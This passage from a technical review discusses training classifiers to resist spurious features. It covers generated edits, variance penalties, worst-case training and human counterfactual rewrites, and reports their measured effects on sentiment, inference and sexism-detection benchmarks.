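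This doesn't contradict Lemma 1. If f is right 95% of the time on nine backgrounds, the core features must contain enough information to reach that accuracy. By the lemma's assumptions, a picture with the tenth background reveals the same core features, so some classifier has an error of at most 0.05 on all ten. That classifier is better than f and g on both criteria. The two criteria conflict only when training fails to find it.

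It might fail for several ordinary reasons. A simple model, such as a linear one, may be unable to handle all ten backgrounds at once. A model trained on little data may not learn what a cow looks like against the difficult background. Early stopping can end training when the network has learned the easy backgrounds but not the hard one.

Rare attribute values widen the gap between the average and the worst case. Many generators draw values at random, so common values count for more in the average. If the tenth background came up once in 1,000 edits, f's average error would be about 0.051, and correcting f's errors on that background would barely lower it. The factor K in the bound then becomes the reciprocal of the rarest value's probability, here 1,000. Learned generators can reproduce the proportions in their training data. In one experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep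 Learning* (2025), half of a generator's range of settings gave digits a red background and half a blue one, matching the equal numbers of red and blue images in its training data.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, ran something close to the ten-background example. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the digit in training but not in the test. An image generator then recoloured the training digits, either at random or by searching for a colour that the classifier got wrong. With a linear classifier and three colours, the results depended on how often the generator had seen each colour:

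| Colours the generator learned from | Random recolouring | Hardest recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

Training on the hardest colour gave nearly the same accuracy throughout, while training on random colours failed once green and blue were rare. In a similar test with a convolutional network and more colours, the gap was about one percentage point (97.63% against 98.79%). Gowal and colleagues attribute the small gap to the colours sharing red, green and blue components, which let the network learn about rare colours from common ones. The network was also more flexible than the linear model, which should reduce the conflict between minimising the average loss and minimising the maximum.

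### Penalising disagreement

The simplest way to bring the average closer to the maximum is to penalise the model when an example and its edit get different outputs:

$$\ell(h(x), y) + \ell(h(x'), y) + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert^2$$

Here x′ is the edited copy, z is the vector of raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A short calculation explains why this helps. For any K numbers with mean m and standard deviation s, the largest is at most

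$$m + s\sqrt{K-1}$$

so a smaller spread of losses across versions means a lower ceiling on the worst one. Classifier f's error rates have a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and 0.14 + 3 × 0.27 is exactly 0.95. If training minimised the mean plus λ times the standard deviation, it would switch from f to g as soon as λ exceeded about 0.22.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, analyse a penalty of this kind. They group examples that show the same object, such as several photographs of one person or several edits of one picture, and penalise the variance within each group:

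$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\ell(Y, h(X))\big] + \lambda\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\widehat{\text{Var}}(h(X)\mid Y, \text{ID})\big]$$

where ID identifies the object. They prove two results. Suppose first that the spurious features, which they call style features, affect the image linearly and the model is a logistic regression. Ordinary training on the pooled examples leaves some weight on style, so a sufficiently large change in style can make the loss as large as one likes. With an infinitely strong penalty and enough grouped examples, the worst-case loss instead approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow.

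Their other result allows more general models but concerns small shifts. If ξ measures the size of the shift relative to the natural variation in style, the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus √ξ times the average standard deviation of the loss within groups. The strength of the penalty therefore corresponds to the size of shift one wants to protect against. For large shifts, the terms omitted from the approximation may dominate.

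In one toy problem with 20,000 training examples, about 500 of which were grouped, the penalty cut the error on shifted data from about 51% to almost zero. The penalty can therefore work when only a small fraction of examples have a partner, at least if the spurious feature is simple.

The effect on real images is smaller. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, compared six ways of measuring disagreement and on balance recommended the squared distance between raw scores. They trained on original pictures and one strong transformation, then tested each picture under the worst of a whole family of transformations. That is accuracy in the sense of W_example. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the results were:

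| Transformation | No augmentation | Plain augmentation | With squared-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 38.3% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| Rotation | 15.3% | 49.0% | 51.1% |
| Contrast | 54.5% | 77.7% | 83.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from augmentation, and the penalty adds two to six points. Compared with plain augmentation, the penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86.3% to 82.0% in the texture test and from 81.1% to 78.1% in the rotation test, but raised it slightly in the contrast test. A very strong penalty makes the model give every input the same output. Wang, Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem that bounds the worst-case error by the ordinary error plus the disagreement. However, it assumes that the model gives the true label a probability of at least 1 under every transformation. Only a model that is always certain and correct satisfies this, so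 the theorem is better read as a motivation for the penalty than as a guarantee.

The penalty adds little computation because training already computes both outputs, but it requires choosing λ. It also relies on sound pairs. For noisy pairs, an alternative is a constraint on disagreement, which is better discussed with errors in the edits.

### Training on the hardest edit

One can also minimise the maximum directly. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write this as

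$$\min_h\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(h(G(x_i,\delta)),\, y_i\big)$$

where G is the generator and δ its setting, for instance how much snow to add. This is the training-set version of W_example. Finding the true maximum is usually infeasible, so they propose two approximations. One draws k random settings and trains on the hardest. The other takes k steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest, which requires a generator that one can differentiate. A third method, for comparison, trains on all k random edits and so minimises an average. Each method needs several runs of the generator for every training example, where ordinary training needs none.

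One test of the random search used photographs of street signs. The generator learned from unlabelled pictures showing clear or moderately bad weather, and the classifier then trained on labelled clear pictures plus generated ones. In the heaviest snow, its accuracy was 70.7%, against 60.9% for a classifier trained on real labelled pictures of both clear and moderately snowy conditions. In the heaviest haze, the corresponding figures were 70.1% and 47.5%. The gap was smaller in somewhat lighter snow, at 88.0% against 86.5%.

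These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the maximum, because the rival classifier trained on different pictures. Robey and colleagues also reported large gains with the averaging method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On pictures with altered brightness, the averaging method was 53.0% accurate, compared with 26.9% for ordinary training. Their published pseudocode also compares random draws by the total loss of a batch of pictures, so it keeps the hardest of k random sets of edits, which need not include the hardest edit for any particular picture.

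Gowal and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, because the same generator produced both the random and the worst-case edits. They changed fine details such as colouring in photographs of celebrities and trained a classifier to recognise smiles. Its accuracy was 90.22% with ordinary training, 90.36% with random edits and 92.29% with the hardest edits they could find. On another facial attribute, random edits lowered accuracy from 78.05% to 76.41%, while the hardest edits raised it to 79.47%. They measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the results show that training on the hardest edits can also improve accuracy outside the worst case.

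The maximum and the penalty work well together. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried every transformation of each picture, selected the one with the highest loss, and penalised differences between the model's outputs for that version and for the original. On pictures rotated by up to 60 degrees in either direction, accuracy was 45.4% with ordinary training, 66.5% when the penalty used one fixed rotation, and 71.1% when it used the rotation with the highest loss.

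A maximum is, however, more sensitive to bad edits than an average. If a generator occasionally turns a cow into something that looks like a camel, that image will often have the highest loss of all the cow's versions because its label is now wrong, and the search for the worst case will repeatedly select it.

Searching for the hardest edit of each example also prepares for a stronger worst case than the one in Lemma 1. A milder alternative works with groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made this approach well known in 2020 with *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each combination of label and attribute value forms a group, and training minimises the loss of the worst group:

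$$\min_h\;\max_{y,\,c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X), y)\mid Y=y,\, C=c\big]$$

Like reweighting, this requires a record of each example's attribute and can depend on a few examples if some group is small. Perfect edits solve both problems because each copy's attribute value is known and the copies can fill every group. The worst group's loss is at least W_label, so keeping it low also keeps the loss low on every distribution in 𝒫.

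Neither kind of maximum helps much once a large network fits all its training examples perfectly. When the average loss is zero, K times the average is also zero, and so is every maximum over the training set. Any remaining gap between backgrounds then comes from how well the network generalises to new examples, which depends, for example, on early stopping and limits on the size of its weights.

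### Using the pairs that change the label

The penalties and maxima above assume that an edit keeps the label. A label-changing edit provides different information: it shows which change to the input should alter the answer. Shuffling the edited examples in with the rest throws away the pairing. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, therefore add a term to the usual loss:

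$$L_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g_i\cdot(x_j - x_i)}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert}$$

where x_i and x_j are the numerical representations of an example and its edit, and g_i is the gradient of the model's output with respect to x_i. The gradient points in the direction in which the output changes fastest, so the extra term is smallest when that direction is the same as the direction of the edit. Suppose a rewrite reverses a review's verdict but leaves the genre alone. If the gradient points exactly along the edit, a small change in genre at right angles to it leaves the output unchanged. This is invariance near the training examples only, and it gives no bound on any of the three worst cases.

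The method needs two extra backward passes per batch. Compared with simply adding the rewrites to the training data, it raised accuracy on film reviews from 82.0% to 83.8% for original test reviews and from 88.7% to 91.2% for edited ones. When Teney and colleagues paired reviews at random instead, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the correct pairing matters.

Later results are less encouraging. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) retested the method with four larger pretrained language models, using reviews and posts from four other sources. Compared with ordinary training on the same rewrites, the method raised average accuracy by 0.3 and 0.5 points for two models and lowered it by 0.8 and 1.9 points for the other two.

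Their own method keeps each example and its rewrite in the same batch and adds a *contrastive loss*, which pulls together the internal representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. For an example i, the loss is

$$L_{CL} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s_{in}/\tau}}\right]$$

where p is an example with the same label, n runs over the examples with other labels, s measures the similarity of two representations, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Training minimises λL_CL plus (1 − λ) times the usual classification loss. One of the examples with another label is i's own rewrite, which draws attention to the edited words. The rest differ from i in many other ways, which should stop the model from relying on those words alone.

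With the language model BERT, this raised average accuracy on the four outside sources from 86.3% to 87.7%. Keeping the pairs together added 0.3 points by itself, and the contrastive loss without pairing added 0.8. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy over five outside tests rose from 52.7% to 55.6%. The method adds two settings to tune, λ and τ. Accuracy rises at first as batches get larger, then levels off or falls slightly, possibly because the many other examples outweigh the rewrite. Qiu and colleagues measured average accuracy in new domains, so we can't tell from their results how accurate the model is at the worst attribute value.

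### Measuring the gap

Edits can also serve as a test. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, propose a set of measures that separate averages from bad cases. For each test patient i, a generator produces X-rays x̃ᵢ(a) with other values a of attributes such as age and sex. With q as the chosen distribution of those values and p̄ᵢ as the average prediction over them, the main measures are

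$$R_{CM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ell(\bar{p}_i, y_i), \qquad R_{IE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[\ell(h(\tilde{x}_i(a)), y_i)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{tail},\alpha} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big(\text{mean loss over the worst fraction } \alpha \text{ of patient } i\text{'s edits}\big)$$

The *interventional expected risk*, R_IE, is the average loss over edits that augmentation minimises, calculated on test patients. The *tail risk* equals this average when α is 1 and rises towards W_example as α shrinks. The *counterfactual marginal risk*, R_CM, averages the predictions before calculating the loss, so errors can cancel. Suppose a sick patient's predicted probability of disease is 0.9 with one sex and 0.1 with the other. The average prediction is 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, but the average loss is 1.20 and the worst is 2.30. R_CM is therefore a poor guide to the performance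 of a model that will be given only one version of each patient.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. They made 16 edits per patient, from two sexes and eight ages, for 5,180 X-ray studies. To create classifiers with a known bias, they raised the predicted score for female patients by increasing amounts:

| Bias added to the score | Ordinary loss | R_CM | R_IE | Worst quarter of edits | Worst edit |
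|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.501 | 0.594 | 1.326 | 1.852 |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.612 | 0.724 | 1.346 | 1.845 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.629 | 0.771 | 1.424 | 1.962 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.677 | 0.919 | 1.431 | 1.997 |

Ordinary loss barely changes with the first two increases in bias, while R_IE rises each time. There were nine such increases in total, counting those in other classifiers with built-in age or sex bias. On average over three runs, R_IE rose in 8.66 of them, the loss on the worst edit in 7.33 and ordinary loss in 6.33. The loss on the worst edit is thus a less reliable indicator of added bias here than R_IE, perhaps because it depends on a single generated picture per patient. Even without added bias, it is about three times the average loss over edits, though the general bound would allow sixteen times.

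In the first row, where no bias was added, the loss is 0.444 on real X-rays but averages 0.594 over the edits. The classifier may be sensitive to age and sex, or the generated pictures may be harder to read, and we can't tell which from these measures. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the generator and testing on outside data.

When the same generator supplies both the training edits and the test edits, the test instead overstates the model's robustness. Suppose a generator changes the ground under a cow but never the colour of the light the ground reflects onto its belly. A model trained on these edits can learn to use the reflected light instead of the ground. In a test with the same generator, the model will appear perfectly invariant, but it will fail on a real beach, where the reflected light changes too.

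Results from Teney and colleagues suggest how large the difference can be. Adding rewritten film reviews to the training data raised accuracy on rewritten test reviews by 33 points, from 55.3% to 88.7%, but by only two to five points on reviews and posts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the old correlations break down in the rewritten reviews and there was more room to improve on them. They found a similar pattern with photographs from which an image model had removed objects. Training on these pictures raised a score for recognising the remaining objects from 58.1 to 64.0 on other edited pictures, but only from 54.8 to 56.0 on pictures with combinations of objects that never occurred in training. A more convincing test would use real examples, or at least a different generator, and report the loss for each attribute value separately.

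## Do human rewrites that change the label make text models more robust?

Training on human rewrites that change the label mostly does make film-review classifiers more robust. Classifiers trained partly on these rewrites judged product reviews and tweets more accurately than classifiers trained on the same number of ordinary film reviews. Later studies found no such advantage for pairs of sentences, and the rewrites made models clearly worse on one kind of test. Most of this evidence comes from the rewrites that Kaushik and colleagues collected in 2019, or from datasets built in the same way.

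### What the editors did

Kaushik and colleagues set aside the longest fifth of reviews from the film site IMDb and took 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. They asked two crowd workers to rewrite each review so that the opposite verdict applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They read every rewrite, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review at random. This left 1,707 reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing, each with its rewrite.

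Some editors only swapped adjectives or changed a rating. Others put "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes, or turned a world that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Two editors of the same review often changed different words. On average, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either of them changed, and the share fell to 16% for the longest reviews. A review evidently has many counterfactuals, even when editors try to change as little as possible.

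The other task was *natural language inference*. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The pairs came from SNLI, a collection of over 500,000 pairs about everyday scenes. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and then did the same with the premise. For example, one premise placed some students in a lecture hall, and a worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" (entailment) to "Students are on the soccer field" (contradiction). Other workers checked the labels, and about 9% of the data failed the check. The training set contained about 1,700 original pairs and 6,700 rewrites, or 8,300 in all.

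### Why "horror" stops predicting a bad review

Horror films get more bad reviews than good ones in the original data, so a classifier that counts words learns to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review. Editors have no reason to change the word, because a horror film can be good. Suppose 80 of 100 horror reviews are negative. After editors rewrite each one to reverse its label, the combined data has 200 horror reviews, 100 negative and 100 positive, and the word no longer predicts the label. The same happens to every word that editors leave unchanged. In the film data these included "script", "minutes" and "my", which all had large weights in a linear classifier trained on the original reviews.

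In general, if the two labels are equally common and C is any attribute that editors leave alone, then

$$P_{\text{aug}}(C \mid Y=1) = \tfrac12\big[P(C\mid Y=1) + P(C\mid Y=0)\big] = P_{\text{aug}}(C\mid Y=0)$$

Nobody has to know what C is.

Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 ordinary reviews plus rewrites of those reviews. The table gives accuracy for three of their five models: a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up weights for individual words; a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text in sequence; and BERT.

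| Model | Training reviews | Original film reviews | Rewritten film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Ordinary | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| SVM | Half rewritten | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| Bi-LSTM | Ordinary | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | Half rewritten | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
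| BERT | Half rewritten | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Across the five models and three outside sources, the rewrites raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other comparison, accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

Horror films mostly get good reviews in the rewritten test set, so the original relation between label and attribute is roughly reversed, much as it is in some members of 𝒫. This makes the rewritten reviews especially relevant to worst-case risk, and the lower of a model's two accuracies on film reviews can serve as a crude worst case. This accuracy rises from 54.3% to 83.7% for the SVM and from 86.1% to 88.5% for BERT. BERT had much less to gain, perhaps because its pretraining had already exposed it to data where the film correlations don't hold.

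The rewriting changed more than the link between genre and verdict, though. If that link were the only difference between the rewritten reviews and the originals, a classifier that ignored genre would do equally well on both. BERT trained on the mixture scores almost seven points higher on the rewrites, so the editors probably stated their verdicts more clearly than real reviewers do.

With sentence pairs, the effect on rewritten test data was larger. BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs was 77.8% accurate on ordinary test pairs but only 44.6% accurate on pairs with a rewritten premise. When the 8,300 training pairs included rewrites, its accuracy was 73.5% on ordinary pairs and 64.6% on pairs with a rewritten premise. Training on 500,000 ordinary pairs raised accuracy on rewritten premises only to 54.3%.

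The reason is that SNLI hypotheses often reveal the label on their own, a known flaw of the dataset. A Bi-LSTM trained on only the hypotheses from 8,300 ordinary pairs was right 60.2% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.7%. When workers rewrite premises, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so it predicts the label less well. After training on the mixture of ordinary and rewritten pairs, the hypothesis-only model scored 44.0%.

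### A model with two features

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small linear model to explain how editing one feature can remove reliance on another. A hidden cause z affects a core feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, but only x₁ affects the label y. With every coefficient and every noise variance equal to 1,

$$x_1 = z + u_1,\qquad x_2 = z + u_2,\qquad y = x_1 + u_y$$

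One can think of x₁ as the amount of praise in a review, x₂ as the amount of romance in the film, and y as the rating that a reader of the review would assign. Least-squares regression of y on the two features gives the weights

$$w_1 = \frac{V_2\,C_{1y} - C_{12}\,C_{2y}}{V_1V_2 - C_{12}^2},\qquad w_2 = \frac{V_1\,C_{2y} - C_{12}\,C_{1y}}{V_1V_2 - C_{12}^2}$$

where V stands for a variance and C for a covariance. Here V₁ = V₂ = 2, C₁₂ = 1, C₁ᵧ = 2 and C₂ᵧ = 1, so the weights are 1 and 0. The regression ignores the spurious feature without any help, because x₁ contains everything that x₂ could reveal about y.

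Now suppose we observe x₁ only through a measurement with an error of variance 1. V₁ rises to 3 and nothing else changes:

$$w_1 = \frac{2\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 1}{3\cdot 2 - 1} = 0.6,\qquad w_2 = \frac{3\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 2}{3\cdot 2 - 1} = 0.2$$

The spurious feature is now useful because it helps guess the part of x₁ that the measurement blurred. These are the weights with unlimited data, so more data doesn't help. As the measurement gets worse, the weights approach 0 and 0.5.

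Now suppose we set x₁ at random, with the same variance as before, and let y follow from it. This breaks the link between x₁ and z, so C₁₂ and C₂ᵧ are both 0. The weight on the spurious feature is then 0, and the weight on the measured core feature is 4/6, or about 0.67. This happens without reducing the measurement noise or intervening on x₂.

Kaushik and colleagues see rewriting as something like this intervention, except that editors give the core feature a second value that makes the other label correct, instead of choosing one at random. Text itself has no measurement error, but they argue that a network's imperfect representation of praise and blame, learned from limited data, has a similar effect. They describe the analogy as speculative.

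The anticausal version starts from what the reviewer thinks. The hidden cause affects both the reviewer's opinion y and some other property q of the review, such as its genre. The opinion produces x₁ and the other property produces x₂:

$$y = z + u_y,\qquad q = z + u_q,\qquad x_1 = y + u_1,\qquad x_2 = q + u_2$$

With all coefficients and variances equal to 1, least squares now gives weights of 0.625 and 0.125 even when the measurement of x₁ is perfect. The words reveal the opinion only imprecisely, so genre still helps predict it. In this version, the experimenters intervene on the label. They decide that the reviewer liked the film after all, and the editor writes what the reviewer would then have written. The opinion no longer depends on z, so the weight on x₂ is again 0.

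Both versions assume that editors leave x₂ alone and that x₁ is the only core feature. If there are several core features and editors change only some of them, the model gives less weight to the unchanged ones as well as to the spurious features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes many of the mixed results to this.

If the edited words are also distributed like those of genuine reviewers with the opposite opinion, the argument behind Lemma 1 applies, and the best classifier for the augmented data is minimax. The actual rewrites don't meet this condition, because a linear classifier could tell them from original reviews with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Words that editors left alone are equally common in both sets, so the difference must come largely from the words they added or removed.

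### Scrambling the edited words

The linear model suggests a test. If the edited words correspond to the core feature, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on everything else, and its accuracy should fall most on data from other sources. Replacing the remaining words should do relatively less damage there. Kaushik and colleagues tried both on the 1,700 original reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when they replaced all the words of one kind:

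| Model | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Edited words | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | All other words | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All other words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Replacing the edited words hurt performance about two to three times as much on Yelp as on film reviews. Replacing the other words hurt performance less on Yelp than on film reviews, and slightly helped the SVM. Replacing words chosen by an attention mechanism or a gradient-based method didn't produce the same pattern.

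They found something similar for sentence pairs, using words that people had highlighted as explaining the label. Scrambling the highlighted words lowered BERT's accuracy by 20 points on SNLI and by 22 to 25 points on MNLI, which draws its pairs from a much wider range of texts. Scrambling the other words lowered it by about 6 points on SNLI and 5 on MNLI. However, they used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and in many of these the highlighted words outnumbered the rest, so the two treatments didn't scramble the same amount of text.

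The results suggest that people can pick out words whose meaning carries over to other sources. This is only indirect evidence about augmentation, because none of the classifiers in the noise test was trained on rewrites.

Kaushik and colleagues also asked whether the editors had to be human. Four systems for *style transfer*, which rewrite text in a different tone, reversed the sentiment of the same reviews. BERT's accuracy on outside data, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples in each test set, was:

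| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| With the best style-transfer system for that test | 78.4% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| With human rewrites | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |

Human rewrites consistently beat the strongest system by two to five points. The systems, which date from 2017 to 2020, processed one sentence at a time and cut off long sentences, so the gap is weak evidence about edits by current language models.

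### The same number of ordinary pairs

The 2019 experiments did not test the sentence-pair models on outside data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) did so in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining. They compared three kinds of training set: the 8,300 pairs that included rewrites, five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs that the editors started from, known as the seeds.

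On MNLI, training on the seeds plus their rewrites gave higher median accuracy than training on the seeds alone, but no higher than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain over the seeds may come simply from more varied language. The seeds contained 21,500 different four-word sequences, while the set with rewrites had 42,500 and the ordinary set of the same size had 60,200. A minimal edit repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a new pair does.

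They also used ten diagnostic sets, each targeting one difficulty, such as antonyms, numbers or spelling errors. On most of them, the rewrites made little difference compared with ordinary data of the same size. The exception was negation, where the model trained with rewrites did worse than both other models, including the one trained on the seeds alone. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label.

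Joshi and He repeated the comparison at equal size and give the accuracies:

| Model | Test | Ordinary pairs | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MNLI | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| RoBERTa | Negation test | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| RoBERTa | MNLI pairs with a negation but no contradiction | 63.3% | 55.7% |

The difference for BERT is within the variation between training runs, while the loss for RoBERTa on MNLI is more than three times that variation. The rewrites helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

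The negation results arose because inserting "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction. SNLI already had a correlation between negation words and contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the rewrites strengthened it. The rewrites did weaken the correlations between labels and the features that editors left unchanged.

### What an edit costs

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this question in terms of budgets, using BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. Crowd workers changed up to four words of a question, aiming to reverse its answer, and kept trying until a RoBERTa model had trouble with the result. Other workers then checked the answers. This produced 17,000 questions from 4,000 seed questions.

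Let r be the cost of an edited question relative to a new one. A group consisting of one seed and c − 1 edits costs 1 + (c − 1)r, so a budget of b new questions pays for

$$\frac{b}{1+(c-1)\,r}$$

groups. With b = 1,500 and groups of four, this comes to 1,500 questions in total if r = 1, about 2,140 if r = 0.6, and 3,000 if r is one third.

When an edited question cost as much as a new one (r = 1), the two were about equally useful. When it cost 60% as much (r = 0.6), Khashabi and colleagues report gains of 9% on questions that experts had edited and 4.5% on MultiRC, another dataset. They actually paid 20 cents per edited question, a third of the estimated 60 cents for a new one, and the gains at that ratio were about 10% and 5%. The MultiRC test had only 260 questions, so 5% of them is 13 questions.

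On this evidence, the main advantage of edits over new examples is that one can afford more of them, but this depends on the task. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that crowd workers take about as long to edit a sentence pair as to write a new one. Edits compare even less favourably for film reviews, because rewrites cost money and ordinary reviews already come with free star ratings.

### Sexism and hate speech

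Detectors of harmful language provide the most direct replication on other tasks. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, replaced part of the training data with human rewrites and kept the total size fixed. The rewrites made up half the data for sentiment and hate speech and a quarter for sexism, where editors had only turned sexist posts into harmless ones. The scores below are macro F1, which gives the two classes equal weight and has a maximum of 1:

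| Task (BERT) | Same source: ordinary | Same source: with rewrites | Other source: ordinary | Other source: with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

One would expect this trade-off when a model gives up spurious attributes. A linear classifier trained with rewrites also gave less weight to incidental words such as "football" and more to gendered words, which the study counted as core features of sexism.

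A year later, much the same team looked at those gendered words again. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested the classifiers on posts that mention women or minorities, some of them harmful and some harmless. They used real posts and HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test detectors. For BERT, the error rates were:

| Test | Harmless but flagged: ordinary | Harmless but flagged: with rewrites | Harmful but missed: ordinary | Harmful but missed: with rewrites |
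|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In three of the four tests, the rewrites made the model flag more harmful posts but also more harmless ones. This may be partly because the model became more likely to flag any post, but the way editors worked suggests a more specific cause. To make "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless, one editor replaced "Females" with "AI". About 79% of the sexism rewrites changed a gendered word, so the model could learn that mentioning women makes a post sexist, and then flag a woman's description of her own experience of sexism.

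### Equal seeds, equal size or equal cost

Part of the dispute comes from asking different questions. Comparisons with equal seeds measure the effect of adding rewrites to a dataset, and the rewrites usually help. Huang and colleagues found this on MNLI. Kaushik and colleagues found it on rewritten reviews, where adding 1,700 rewrites to 19,000 ordinary reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 88.3% to 93.9%. This is the relevant comparison when researchers can't get more original examples, as with a rare disease or a language with few written records.

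Comparing training sets of equal size is the stricter test, and it shows whether an edited example contributes something an ordinary one doesn't. On outside data, edits pass this test for film reviews and sexism detection but not for sentence pairs, so size alone can't explain the conflicting results. Comparing sets of equal cost matters most to anyone with a budget, and only Khashabi and colleagues, among the studies here, varied cost systematically.

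The benefit of rewrites also depends on the text model. In the causal version of the linear model, the spurious feature has weight only because the core feature is measured with noise. If better pretraining reduced the variance of that noise from 1 to 0.1, the spurious weight would drop from 0.2 to about 0.03 without any rewrites, leaving little for them to correct. This would fit BERT's small gain on film reviews compared with the SVM's, and RoBERTa's lack of any gain on sentence pairs. But in the anticausal version, a weight of 0.125 remains even with perfect measurement, so better pretraining wouldn't entirely remove the need for rewrites.

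### Does out-of-domain accuracy measure robustness to interventions?

Moving from film reviews to Amazon reviews only loosely matches a shift within 𝒫, where only the attribute's relation to the label changes. The move changes the vocabulary, the length of the texts, the writers, the share of positive reviews and many correlations at once, though some correlations may not change.

The linear example shows how the two can come apart. Take the weights from ordinary training (0.6 and 0.2) and those from training after the intervention (0.67 and 0), and calculate the mean squared error when the correlation between the core and spurious features changes but their variances don't:

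| Correlation at deployment | Ordinary training | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| None | 1.76 | 1.67 |
| Reversed | 1.92 | 1.67 |

The second predictor is invariant and has the lower worst-case error, but it would do worse than the first on an outside dataset where the old correlation persists. In a realistic example from Kaushik and colleagues, a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks. A poor result on outside data therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on spurious attributes.

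A good result on outside data doesn't prove that a model ignores spurious attributes, either. Label frequencies can contribute to the gain from rewrites. The outside test sets of 2019 had unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. When Kaushik and colleagues balanced them and repeated the comparison, the advantage of rewrites on Amazon reviews shrank from 15.7 points to 4.3 for naive Bayes, a simple word-counting model. For BERT on Twitter, it grew from 3.6 points to 10.2. The sexism detector is a more serious example. Its score on outside data rose by ten points, but its false alarms on harmless posts about women more than doubled.

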